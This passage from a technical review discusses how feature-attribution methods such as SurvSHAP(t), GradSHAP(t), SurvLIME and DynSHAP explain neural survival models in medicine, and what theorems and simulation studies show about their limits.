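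Langbein and colleagues fully prove that a plain Cox model shows such interactions on the hazard scale. For the survival scale, they argue only that survival is a monotone function of the accumulated hazard. This isn't sufficient, because the logarithm is also monotone, yet it removes the interaction. But direct calculation, as in the example, shows that the interactions appear on the survival scale too.

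The result casts doubt on one of their interpretations. They explained the survival predictions of a model built from decision trees for 77 patients with an eye cancer. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but the pair term was negative, which they took to suggest redundancy in the model. The same pattern appears in the two-factor Cox model at the first date for a patient with neither A nor B, where the absence of each factor raises her predicted survival and the pair term is −0.026. The redundancy may be real, but only a calculation on the log-hazard scale could separate it from the effect of the exponential.

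Changes over time can spread in a similar way. Langbein and colleagues give an example with three independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a log-hazard (relative to the baseline) of

x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + t · x₁ · x₂².

Only the last term, which involves x₁ and x₂ together, changes with time. To find the term for x₁ alone, SurvFD averages over the other two features, which replaces x₂² with its mean of 1 and leaves x₁² − 1 + t · x₁. The attribution curve for x₁ rises or falls steadily over time, even though the formula gives x₁ an effect of its own that is constant over time. On the hazard scale, the attribution for x₃ also changes with time, because its contribution is multiplied by the time-varying average of everything else.

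The proofs cover only models in which the features multiply a baseline hazard, so they don't apply to DeepHit. Langbein and colleagues explained a DeepHit-type network for one breast cancer patient, using tissue images and eight clinical features. The pairs of features that interacted differed somewhat between her survival probability and her probability of dying at a particular date. This is weak evidence because it comes from one patient, but the dependence on scale probably also occurs outside Cox-type models.

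### Two ways to fill in a hidden value

The Shapley calculation described above uses the marginal method, which fills in unknown features from all the reference patients. The conditional method uses only those who resemble the patient in the known features. If the features are independent, the two methods agree.

Suppose x₁ is a patient's creatinine and x₂ is her urea, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. The network uses only creatinine, and its log-hazard is x₁. The patient is one standard deviation above average on both.

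| Known features | Marginal guess | Conditional guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 1 | 1 |
| Urea | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Marginal attribution gives creatinine 1 and urea 0. Conditional attribution also uses the fact that the expected creatinine is 0.8 when urea is 1. Creatinine therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after urea, an average of 0.6. Urea adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.4.

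Langbein and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a feature has no effect on the log-hazard, its marginal term is zero at all times. Its conditional term is not zero if the feature is correlated with one that does have an effect, and this term can change over time if the other feature's effect does. They also compared the two methods on 1,000 simulated patients. A third feature was absent from the risk formula but had a correlation of 0.9 with a feature in it. Marginal attribution assigned this third feature no effect, while conditional attribution assigned it an effect that changed over time and interactions that the formula did not contain.

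Which method to use depends on the question. The marginal method is the right one for describing the network. The conditional method suits someone who has only the urea result and wants to know what the network would probably predict. However, a doctor who reads the conditional value of 0.4 for urea may think that a laboratory error in the urea result would distort the prediction. It would not, because the network does not use urea. The conditional method also gives a share to any accepted clinical marker that is correlated with the features the network uses, which makes the list of features look more medical than the network is.

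Marginal attributions still depend on the correlations among features if the features interact. Langbein and colleagues used the same simulated patient and the same form of risk formula throughout, with an interaction between x₁ and x₃ that grew over time, and changed only the correlation among the features. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the average attribution to x₁ went from −0.62 to +1.78. In a formula without interactions, the attribution hardly changed.

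The marginal method also runs the network on combinations of values that almost never occur in real patients. Suppose a patient's creatinine and urea are both two standard deviations above average. To hide her urea, the method combines her creatinine with the urea of each reference patient, and about one in six of these has a urea at least one standard deviation below average. If creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.8, only about one real patient in a million has a creatinine that far above the urea. The network has had no training data there, so its output could be anything.

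To see what this does to an explanation, add a term to the network so that its log-hazard is

x₁ + 5 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 3).

The new term is zero unless creatinine exceeds urea by more than three standard deviations, so the old and new networks agree on practically every patient a hospital will see. For the patient with both values at 2, the marginal attributions for creatinine and urea are 2 and 0 in the old network, and 2.21 and −0.21 in the new one. Urea now seems to protect her slightly, purely because of how the new network handles impossible hybrids. Conditional attribution avoids most of these hybrids, but it requires estimating the distribution of the hidden features given every possible set of known ones. Some newer methods attempt this for measurements that change over time.

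### What an attribution reveals about a small change

If the model's behaviour far from the patient can alter her attributions, they may be a poor guide to its behaviour near her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how poor a guide they can be. The paper considers a user who has seen only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds to a small change in one feature, for instance whether a lower lactate would lower the predicted risk.

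Three invented networks predict log-hazard from lactate alone. Half the reference patients have a lactate of 1 and half have 4, and the patient being explained has 2. Each network predicts a log-hazard of 0 for her and −1 for every reference patient. Between lactates of 1.5 and 2.5, the first network's output is flat, the second's rises with lactate, and the third's falls. The attribution to lactate is her prediction minus the average prediction for the reference patients, 0 − (−1), so it is +1 in all three. A doctor who reads "+1 for lactate" cannot tell whether a slightly lower lactate would lower the prediction, raise it or leave it unchanged.

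The theorem has conditions on the method, the data and the model:

- The method must have local accuracy (which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness) and be linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.
- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the reference patients must have values outside that neighbourhood.
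- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, any rule that uses the attribution to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as "flat" and "rising", can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case. The rule's sensitivity and specificity, each measured on the model for which it does worst, add up to at most 1. The proof constructs pairs of models that, like the lactate networks, behave differently near the patient but have equal attributions.

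The log-hazard of a network such as DeepSurv meets these conditions, so the theorem covers Shapley and Integrated Gradients explanations of it at any fixed time. The third condition does not strictly hold for survival probabilities, because they must stay between 0 and 1. The lactate example still applies to them, because it only requires curves with the same value at the patient and the same average over the reference patients.

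Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case, in very simple models and in trained networks. The simple models were curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. In the cases they analysed, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether a higher value would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, but no method did on the three image sets.

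None of the eight data sets contained patients or survival times, so the size of the problem in a survival network trained on hospital records is unknown. The theorem doesn't imply that the attributions are wrong. The +1 for lactate is a correct comparison with the reference patients, but it is a mistake to use it to answer questions about changing the lactate, which many doctors would want to ask.

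Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't, and the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But the inference is still unsafe, because a Shapley value is an average, so a criterion that raises the hazard ratio alongside some criteria and lowers it alongside others can have a value near zero.

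The gradient is reliable for very small changes because it is by definition the local slope. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. In an example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. A hospital can do that many runs for one patient. The lactate edit in the pneumonia example was a small version of this test.

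### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility theorem concerns the ranking of features when training is partly random. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the network's attributions do, stable if it stays the same for every network that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it leaves no ties. This completeness is unrelated to Bilodeau's.

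Suppose one training run produces a network that relies mostly on creatinine, and another run on the same data produces one that relies mostly on urea. A complete ranking must put one of these two features first, say creatinine. A stable ranking keeps creatinine first for both networks, so it is unfaithful to the second. A proof-checking program has verified this argument, which assumes only that two such networks exist.

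If two features are interchangeable in the data and in the training procedure, each ranks first half the time across training runs. Creatinine and urea are not interchangeable, because urea also rises with dehydration or a bleeding stomach. If one of them predicts death clearly better, the order will be the same in most training runs. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, but they used boosted decision trees. For neural networks, they say that the imbalance between correlated features depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and they give no general formula.

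One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. The averaged ranking describes which features networks of this kind tend to use. But the hospital runs a single network, which may rely almost entirely on urea. Conditional attribution does not solve this problem either, at least when the two features have equal causal effects.

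### Attributions and causes

Marginal attribution replaces one value in a patient's record, such as creatinine, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the prediction changes. Some researchers call the method interventional, but it intervenes on the network's input, not on the patient. For example, the number of lactate tests can raise a patient's predicted risk of death, but ordering fewer tests would not prevent any deaths.

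Even when a feature has a causal effect, treatment rarely changes that feature alone. Dialysis, for example, lowers creatinine and urea and corrects potassium, whereas an attribution for creatinine compares creatinine values while holding the other features at values the method fills in.

Many models include treatments as features, and their attributions are especially easy to misread as treatment effects. In *Extending the Neural Additive Model for Survival Analysis with EHR Data*, Peroni, Kurban and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 1,980 breast cancer patients. The network assigns a higher risk to chemotherapy without radiotherapy than to radiotherapy alone or to both. Doctors choose treatments according to how advanced the tumour is, so the treatment carries information about the tumour, and the nine features include neither its size nor its stage. The difference in risk therefore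 doesn't show that adding radiotherapy would help a patient on chemotherapy. Peroni and colleagues point out that the network doesn't model causality.

Better attribution methods cannot show whether attributions match causal effects. Two different disease processes can produce the same records, for instance if a drug harms patients in one and is merely given to sicker patients in the other. Training on the same records gives the same network, and therefore the same attributions. Whether these match causal effects depends on how the data came about, and establishing that requires a randomised trial or assumptions about what drove the doctors' choices.

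### Networks built to be read

Some researchers avoid attribution by building survival networks in which each feature's contribution can be read directly. The neural additive model trains a small separate network for each feature and adds the outputs, so the log-hazard is g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ). Plotting each g as a curve shows everything the model does. CoxNAM applies this design to the Cox model. TimeNAM, from Peroni and colleagues, also feeds time into each network, so a feature's contribution can change during follow-up. Their TimeNA2M adds networks for up to five pairs of features.

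*Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* (Van Ness and Udell, 2024) introduces the survival model DyS. It gives each feature one output per time step and adds these up across features and selected pairs of features. A softmax function then turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. DyS can also drop features during training.

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) keeps the form of the Cox model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, but a network computes each patient's weights from all of her features. Unlike an additive model, it can therefore represent any interaction.

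The table compares these models with black-box networks. The first five rows are from Peroni and colleagues, the next two from Alabdallah and colleagues and the last from Van Ness and Udell. The scores are C-indices, except in the last row, which gives a related measure, the time-averaged area under the curve.

| Data | Linear Cox | Readable network | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (METABRIC) | 0.635 | 0.661 (TimeNA2M) | 0.650 (DeepSurv) |
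| Seriously ill hospital patients | 0.570 | 0.622 (TimeNA2M) | 0.610 (DeepSurv) |
| Breast cancer (Rotterdam and German data) | 0.663 | 0.683 (TimeNA2M) | 0.672 (DeepSurv) |
| Heart attack | 0.745 | 0.755 (TimeNA2M) | 0.809 (DeepSurv) |
| Stomach cancer screening, Seoul | 0.763 | 0.766 (TimeNA2M) | 0.763 (DeepSurv) |
| Simulated, with an interaction | 0.500 | 0.708 (CoxNAM), 0.779 (CoxSE) | 0.779 (DeepSurv) |
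| US cancer registry, 458,117 patients | 0.801 | 0.839 (CoxNAM), 0.844 (CoxSE) | 0.844 (DeepSurv) |
| Heart failure, about 670,000 patients | too slow to fit | 0.826 (DyS) | 0.829 (DeepHit) |

On real data the readable networks mostly match the black boxes. TimeNA2M's leads are small, and most are within the variation between test splits. They come partly from modelling effects that change over time, which DeepSurv cannot do because it assumes proportional hazards. The heart-attack data are an exception to this match, but they contain duplicate records. Peroni and colleagues suspect that the less constrained models memorised patients who appeared in both the training and test sets. The simulated row shows how much performance a purely additive model loses when an interaction matters. On the heart-failure data, DyS used 45 to 65 of the 2,410 features, while DeepHit used all of them.

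Bilodeau's theorem also does not apply to a curve, because a curve shows the network's response at every value of the feature, not just one number. But in a Cox-type additive model, the overall height of each curve is arbitrary. Adding 2 to the whole curve for creatinine changes no risk ratio, because the baseline hazard absorbs it. Alabdallah and colleagues trained CoxNAM on simulated data with three features of known importance. It reached the same C-index as the other models but ranked the features in the wrong order. They blame the lack of constraints on the curves. Arbitrary offsets are a likely cause, since they ranked the features by the mean absolute size of the contributions, which depends on the offsets. Centring each curve on zero would remove the problem.

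DyS has a stronger form of this ambiguity. Adding the same amount to the softmax inputs at every time step does not change the output, so the plot for age in year one can slope steeply yet have no effect on the prediction if the plots for all other years have the same slope. Readers have to compare the plots across time, which the importance score in DyS does not do because it averages absolute outputs.

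The weights in CoxSE can differ from the sensitivity of the risk to each feature, which is how Alabdallah and colleagues present them. The model multiplies each weight by the feature's value, so if the log-risk is 3x², the weight must be 3x to give the right risk, but the slope is 6x. A penalty during training pulls the weights towards the slopes, but for a function like this they cannot match without making the predictions worse. A doctor who read the weight as the effect of a small change would underestimate that effect by half.

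The contributions also add up only on the log-hazard scale for TimeNAM and CoxSE, and only on the scale of the softmax input for DyS. Converting them into survival probabilities brings back the interactions from the two-factor example.

Correlated features are a problem for additive networks too. One network may use creatinine alone, while another gives half the weight to urea. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the networks' risk scores have a correlation of 0.95. Each network's curves describe that network exactly, and the theorem of Caraker and colleagues applies to both. Van Ness and Udell drop features during training partly because correlated features can make each other look less important, but dropping urea shows only that the network does not need it.

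The Seoul data show that a feature's contribution can be read exactly from a model and still be far from its causal effect. TimeNA2M, trained on 59,540 people without stomach cancer and 248 with it, got the direction right for the main known risk factors, including infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. But it also associated higher salt intake with a lower risk of stomach cancer, which contradicts earlier research. Peroni and colleagues suggest that the self-reported salt intake may be unreliable, or that people with stomach trouble may already have cut down on salt. They consider it an advantage that clinicians can correct such a network by editing its curves. Flattening the salt curve would bring the network into line with the literature, but if the second explanation is right, it would also remove information about who is already ill.

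## Tests on simulated patients whose true risk factors are known

Theorems limit what an attribution can mean, but they don't show how well a method works on a trained network. Real patients are a poor test because nobody knows the true explanation of a prediction about them. Researchers therefore simulate patients by writing down a formula for the hazard and generating records and death times from it. They then train a model on this data and compare the method's explanation with the formula.

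To generate a death time, the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and finds the time at which the patient's survival function falls to U. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per month and U = 0.3, that time is about 12 months, because exp(−0.1 × 12) is about 0.3. If a risk factor doubles the hazard, the same U gives a death time of about 6 months. The researcher then ends some patients' follow-up early to imitate censoring.

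An attribution is supposed to describe the model, so if the model has badly learned the formula used to simulate the patients, a faithful attribution will disagree with that formula.

### SurvSHAP(t) against SurvLIME

Krzyziński and colleagues tested SurvSHAP(t) on 1,000 simulated patients with five features. Three features had constant effects on the hazard and one had practically none. The fifth, which a patient either has or lacks, had a log hazard ratio of

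−0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln t.

The feature's effect on the hazard is negative until t is about 2.1 and positive afterwards, so the feature protects patients at first and harms them later. The study explained the predictions of a Cox model, which cannot represent this reversal, and of a random survival forest, which can. It did not test a neural network.

A feature's attribution curve was counted as changing sign in a patient if it spent at least 5% of the follow-up above zero and at least 5% below it. The reversing feature's curve changed sign in 95% of patients in the forest and 0% in the Cox model. Since the patients were the same, SurvSHAP(t) picked up a difference between the models. But in the forest, the noise feature's curve also changed sign in 48% of patients. A curve that hovers around zero crosses it often, so a change of sign means little unless the attribution is also large.

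Krzyziński and colleagues expected no sign changes in the Cox model, where every effect is constant. The two yes/no features had none, but the three continuous features changed sign in 1.5% to 7.2% of patients. Exact Shapley values can also change sign. Suppose a model has one continuous feature with a constant effect, and a patient is in the middle of its range. Half of the reference patients have half her hazard, and the other half have twice her hazard. When her cumulative hazard is 0.1, her predicted survival is 0.905 and the reference average is 0.885, so the feature gets +0.020. When her cumulative hazard is 2, her predicted survival is 0.135 and the reference average is 0.193, so the feature gets −0.058. This can't happen with a yes/no feature, because no patient can be between the two values.

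Comparing SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME required a true ranking of the features for each patient. Both methods therefore explained a Cox model, whose coefficients can be read directly, and the true ranking ordered the features by the absolute value of coefficient times feature value. This ranking is true of the model itself, so errors in training do not affect the comparison. Each method's score was a rank correlation with the true ranking that gives more weight to the top places, where 1 means an identical order.

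| Simulated data | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Features centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Features centred elsewhere | 0.454 | 0.745 |

The lower scores in the second row are partly due to the reference ranking, which multiplies each feature's value by its true coefficient. One feature there averages −8 and has a true coefficient of −0.15, so a patient with exactly the average value gets 1.2 for it, usually enough for first place. Her Shapley value for that feature is close to zero because her value is average. SurvLIME ranks features by the same product as the reference, so this comparison favours SurvLIME, but it still did worse.

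SurvLIME's poor performance here is odd, because it explains a model by fitting a Cox model to it, and the model being explained was itself a Cox model, so a perfect fit existed. The fault must lie in how SurvLIME samples and weights its synthetic neighbours, or in the code, which Krzyziński and colleagues had to write themselves because no public version existed.

They repeated the comparison on random survival forests, which have no known true ranking, so they used permutation importance as the reference. SurvLIME's rankings were close to random on the first data set, while SurvSHAP(t) clearly picked out the two features that mattered. This comparison is weaker evidence, because permutation importance does not measure what the forest uses.

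### A feature whose effect reverses

Langbein and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on neural networks. They simulated 10,000 patients with three independent features whose log hazard ratios were 1.7, −2.4 and 0. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the hazard by 5.5 for the first feature and by 0.09 for the second. Few real risk factors are this strong. They trained DeepSurv, Cox-Time and DeepHit on 9,500 of the patients, and all three reached a C-index of about 0.81. For two randomly chosen test patients, the gradients in all three networks had the right signs, were larger in magnitude for the second feature than for the first, and were close to zero for the third.

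The second experiment is more informative. The log-hazard, apart from the baseline, was

−3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 2.4x₃ + 6x₁ ln t,

where x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and a fourth feature had no effect. The coefficient of x₁ is −3 + 6 ln t, which is zero at t = 1.65. The effect on survival reverses later, because patients with a high x₁ first have to lose the lead they have built up. Around x₁ = 0.5, this happens at t = 2.1, which fits the turning point of t = 2 that Langbein and colleagues give. Their main text calls the feature harmful before this point and protective after it. The formula implies the opposite, and so does BIPS's *Sim time dependent*, a walk-through of the experiment from the institute where they work.

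| Network | C-index | Brier score | Gradients show the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 0.860 | 0.060 | no |
| Cox-Time | 0.850 | 0.058 | yes |
| DeepHit | 0.805 | 0.095 | yes |

DeepSurv had the best C-index even though its proportional hazards assumption prevents it from representing the reversal. A hospital that chose its network by C-index would have picked the one that was wrong about x₁ for part of the follow-up, and could have discovered the error only from the explanation.

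This is also a better test of faithfulness than the first experiment. Effects were constant there, so a method could get the right answer from the patient data while ignoring the network. Here, a method that reported a reversal for DeepSurv would have matched the formula but misdescribed the network.

GradSHAP(t) gave sensible results for the two patients that Langbein and colleagues show for Cox-Time. For the patient with a low x₁ of 0.19, the feature raised predicted survival at later times. For the patient with an x₁ of 0.75, it contributed strongly early on and lowered predicted survival later. GradSHAP(t) also attributed part of this time-varying effect to the other features. Langbein and colleagues attribute this spillover to the network, which has to learn the form of the effect from the data. But they explained survival probabilities, where the attributions for features with constant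 effects change over time anyway, so this experiment can't show how much of the spillover came from the network.

### Running time and rankings

GradSHAP(t) is meant to be a faster alternative to SurvSHAP(t). Langbein and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 simulated patients and timed how long both methods took to explain 100 further patients as the number of features increased. GradSHAP(t) was always faster, and the gap widened with more features. Sampling 50 points between each baseline and the patient, instead of 5, made GradSHAP(t) slower, but it was still faster than SurvSHAP(t).

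The study also measured how close each method came to local accuracy, and GradSHAP(t) nearly matched SurvSHAP(t) even with few points. This score depends only on the sum of the attributions, so a method that swapped those of albumin and age would do equally well.

To test how the methods divide a prediction among features, Langbein and colleagues simulated five features with evenly increasing effects on the log-hazard and ranked them for 300 patients. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) gave nearly identical rankings for all three networks. Both mostly followed the order in the simulation formula, with some errors in third place. SurvLIME spread the features much more evenly over the five places. Since GradSHAP(t) approximates the same quantity as SurvSHAP(t), their agreement shows only that the approximation is good. Their agreement with the formula is the stronger result, although the test covered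 only five independent features.

### Records with a history

The simulated patients so far have had one record each. The most careful early simulation of longer records used a yes/no outcome instead of survival times. In *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) simulated insurance claims made up of 45 kinds of event. Ten were serious diagnoses, ten aggravating conditions, ten protective treatments and fifteen noise. A patient with two serious diagnoses and one aggravating condition had a 90% chance of the bad outcome, and one with two protective treatments had a 10% chance. In a second data set, recent events also counted for more than old ones.

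Cheong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a patient's events in order, and checked whether the events an explanation ranked highest were the ones that had determined the patient's risk. The scores are the average overlap between these two sets of events, where 1 is perfect.

| Explanation of the recurrent network | Order irrelevant | Recent events count more |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.99 | 0.81 |
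| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Self-attention weights | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Dot-product attention weights | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Dot-product attention, the simplest kind, was almost useless as an explanation, although the network that used it predicted well. This is a reason to be cautious about reading the attention weights in Dynamic-DeepHit as an explanation, though that network uses a different form of attention and predicts survival.

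The overlap also depended on how long the model had trained. For boosted decision trees, it peaked at 0.764 after 11 rounds and had fallen to 0.723 by round 19, when the predictions were best. Slightly oversized recurrent networks showed a similar pattern. Cheong and colleagues recommend tracking the overlap with known risk factors during training and using both it and predictive performance to decide when to stop. But a model that has started to fit noise uses noise events, and a faithful explanation should list them. The overlap may therefore have fallen because the model got worse, while the explanations stayed accurate.

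Blood tests repeated over time raise a further difficulty because their values form so many subsets. A patient with five tests at each of ten visits has 50 values and about 10¹⁵ subsets. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) explains that TimeSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP to sequences, reduces this number by splitting the history into parts. It groups the early observations together. WindowSHAP groups neighbouring measurements into windows and treats each window as one feature. Its dynamic version uses narrow windows where the attributions are large and wide ones elsewhere. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) recommends this for distinguishing a year of gradual decline from a shock in the last week, a distinction that also matters for a patient's creatinine.

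The number of windows may matter more than where their boundaries fall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series and found this pattern. Windows of equal length did as well as the other methods or better. That study concerned classification, and TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP were not designed for survival curves either, but two methods from 2026 were.

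### DynSHAP: one player for each feature and time

Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, apply Shapley values to a patient's whole history. Each player in Shapley's game is now a feature in a particular period, such as albumin in the third year. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the follow-up into periods of equal length and average each feature's measurements within a period. This gives a grid with one cell for each feature and period.
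2. Draw a random set of cells to treat as known.
3. Keep the patient's own values in the known cells and take the values for the other cells from reference patients.
4. Run the network on these hybrid histories and average the predicted survival at each future date of interest.
5. Repeat this for many sets of cells and regress the predictions on which cells were known, with the same weights as in SurvSHAP(t). The coefficients are the attributions.

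The result is a heat map for each future date. A variant adds the cells one at a time in random orders and averages the changes in the prediction.

Both versions are marginal, so they produce implausible histories when measurements are repeated. Suppose a patient's bilirubin is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at three visits. If the method replaces the middle value with one from a patient with liver failure, the network may receive 1.0, 14 and 1.2.

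Temporal DynSHAP is meant to prevent this. For each feature and period, it fits a linear regression on the values of all features in the previous period. It fills a hidden cell with the regression's prediction plus random noise, and draws hidden values in the first period from the reference patients. Because the regression uses only the previous period, the method ignores a known third visit when it fills in a hidden second visit, although the third is highly informative about the second. A linear regression with noise can also fill a yes/no treatment with a value such as 0.7 or −0.1.

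All versions give zero attribution to any cell with no measurement. This follows the missingness condition for Shapley values, but it suits health records badly because a missing measurement can itself be informative. Dynamic-DeepHit can learn from its missing-value markers that clinicians rarely order a lactate test for a patient who looks well, but the heat map cannot show this.

### DynSHAP's results

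Anokhina and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated patients with four features: a blood marker that changed slowly, so that each value was close to the one before; a treatment that reduced risk and started at a random time, or never; a fixed risk factor; and noise. They trained DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit on these patients.

The ground truth was the trained network's conditional Shapley values, computed with the distributions that had generated the data. This is a clear improvement on comparing the explanation with the formula, because the network's training errors do not count against the explanation. The table gives the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

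| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal DynSHAP | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |
| Landmark SHAP | 0.0269 | 0.0322 |

Landmark SHAP explains a snapshot of the patient at each visit, without the earlier history. It did worse than random noise on both networks.

Temporal DynSHAP had half the error of the marginal version on DySurv but twice its error on Dynamic-DeepHit, where it was no better than noise by this measure. By mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, it beat noise on Dynamic-DeepHit (0.0131 against 0.0195) but still had more than twice the error of the marginal version.

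Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear correlations in the data. This doesn't quite explain the result, because hidden cells are filled in using correlations among the patients' values, which are the same for both networks. A likelier reason is that the regressions fill in somewhat wrong values and Dynamic-DeepHit is more sensitive to them. The errors on the two networks are also not directly comparable. Random noise has more than three times the error on Dynamic-DeepHit, so the true attributions there are probably larger.

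The good result came from DySurv, the weaker network. Its Brier score on the simulated patients was 0.258, slightly worse than the score of about 0.25 for a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of survival at every date. Dynamic-DeepHit scored 0.140.

The choice of ground truth also favours the temporal version, because Anokhina and colleagues generated the true values with the same sampling procedure, using the real distributions in place of the fitted regressions. The marginal version estimates a different quantity, which describes how the network uses its inputs. Its error of 0.0064 on DySurv includes the difference between the two quantities as well as estimation error, so a perfect marginal method would not have zero error. The comparison therefore does not show that the marginal heat map misrepresents DySurv.

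One check used a linear model with independent features, where the two aims coincide and a short formula gives the exact values. The marginal versions matched the formula to within rounding error, while Temporal DynSHAP had an error of about 0.05, probably because its regressions fitted chance correlations. Temporal DynSHAP did not do better in a deletion test on DySurv either.

### DynSurvX: features first, then time

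Nguyen and Guilloux's method, DynSurvX, works in two phases instead of dividing a prediction among all features and times at once. It usually explains the restricted survival time.

The first phase treats each marker's whole history as one feature, alongside fixed features such as age. The method estimates a Shapley value for each feature, converts the absolute values into shares that add up to 1, and drops the markers whose shares fall below a threshold. To set the threshold, Nguyen and Guilloux sort each patient's shares from largest to smallest, average the sorted lists over patients and cut at the first large drop.

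In the second phase, the method examines the remaining markers one at a time, starting with a single window that covers the marker's whole history. In each round, it computes Shapley values for the current windows, converts them into shares and halves every window whose share reaches a threshold. With four windows, the threshold is at most a quarter, and it falls as the number of windows grows. Because the shares add up to 1, at least one window always reaches the threshold. Splitting therefore ends only after a fixed number of rounds or when the important windows are too short to halve.

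Suppose a patient has 20 measurements of each of five markers. If only bilirubin and albumin pass the first phase, DynSurvX divides just those two histories and never analyses all 100 measurements together. Across one simulated and two clinical data sets, it needed 41% to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP. The saving matters because the explanation must be recomputed after each new blood test.

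The drawback is that the first phase would drop a marker that is important at two times but unimportant overall, for example one whose early value raises the prediction by four months and whose late value lowers it by four. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that a marker with a strong but brief effect may be lost, and recommend trying several thresholds.

### A mismatch with more than one cause

Nguyen and Guilloux tested DynSurvX on 1,000 simulated patients, each with three fixed features and five markers recorded 57 times on average. Two of the markers affect a hidden level of risk, one five times as strongly as the other, and the event happens when that level reaches 12. The hidden level is a weighted sum of all past marker values plus other terms. Nguyen and Guilloux used the relative sizes of the weights as the true importance of each marker at each time.

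These weights are the same for every patient, whereas a Shapley value also depends on how unusual the patient's feature values are. Nguyen and Guilloux say that the two are not equivalent. They compare only the overall patterns, and do so by eye.

Of the three models explained, CoxSig had the explanation closest to the true pattern, including the early and recent effects. CoxSig is a penalised Cox model that uses a mathematical summary of each marker's path. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the method found the most influential marker but gave recent measurements more weight than the simulation's formula does. For DySurv, it spread importance widely over the features. CoxSig also predicted best, with the highest C-index and the lowest Brier score.

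The experiment shows only that when a model has learned more of the formula, its explanation looks more like the formula. This does not mean that explanations are more reliable for better models, because the explanations for the two neural networks could be perfectly faithful. Dynamic-DeepHit, for example, may really rely on recent measurements. Nguyen and Guilloux concede that, when a model predicts poorly, they cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from the model, from DynSurvX or from both.

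CoxSig also had an advantage because it assumes, as the simulation does, that events depend on a hidden state that changes with the markers, and because Nguyen and Guilloux helped develop it. With three models and one simulated data set, the link between good prediction and good explanation could easily be a coincidence of this design.

DynSurvX also did better than two other methods on the simulated patients. JointLIME fits a simpler statistical model of the markers and the event around one patient, much as SurvLIME fits a Cox model, and it missed several influential features. WindowSHAP found the main markers but estimated their importance and timing less accurately. Nguyen and Guilloux evaluated only 50 subsets of windows for WindowSHAP because of memory limits, after finding that 100 gave similar results.

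An experimenter can separate errors in the trained model from errors in the attribution method by skipping the training and running the method directly on the hazard formula, which is itself a model. Any disagreement with the formula's exact Shapley values then comes from the method. This takes little work, and it would have shown whether DynSurvX finds the right times when the model is correct.

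### What the simulated patients lack

Simulated records are much simpler than hospital records. The features in the GradSHAP(t) experiments are independent of each other, so these experiments don't test how a network handles correlated measurements such as creatinine and urea. In the DynSHAP simulation, treatment starts at a random time regardless of the blood marker, and visits occur at random intervals. None of these simulations includes doctors ordering tests because they are worried or prescribing drugs because a patient is getting worse.

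Suppose that half the patients in a simulation have a severe form of a disease, which raises their log-hazard by 2. A doctor gives all of them, and nobody else, a drug that lowers it by 0.5. The record contains the drug but not the severity. Treated patients then have a log-hazard 1.5 higher than the others, so a well-trained network will predict a higher risk for anyone on the drug. A faithful attribution will show the drug raising the predicted risk, even though the drug lowers the hazard in the simulation's formula. A study that scored explanations by their agreement with the formula would mark this attribution as wrong.

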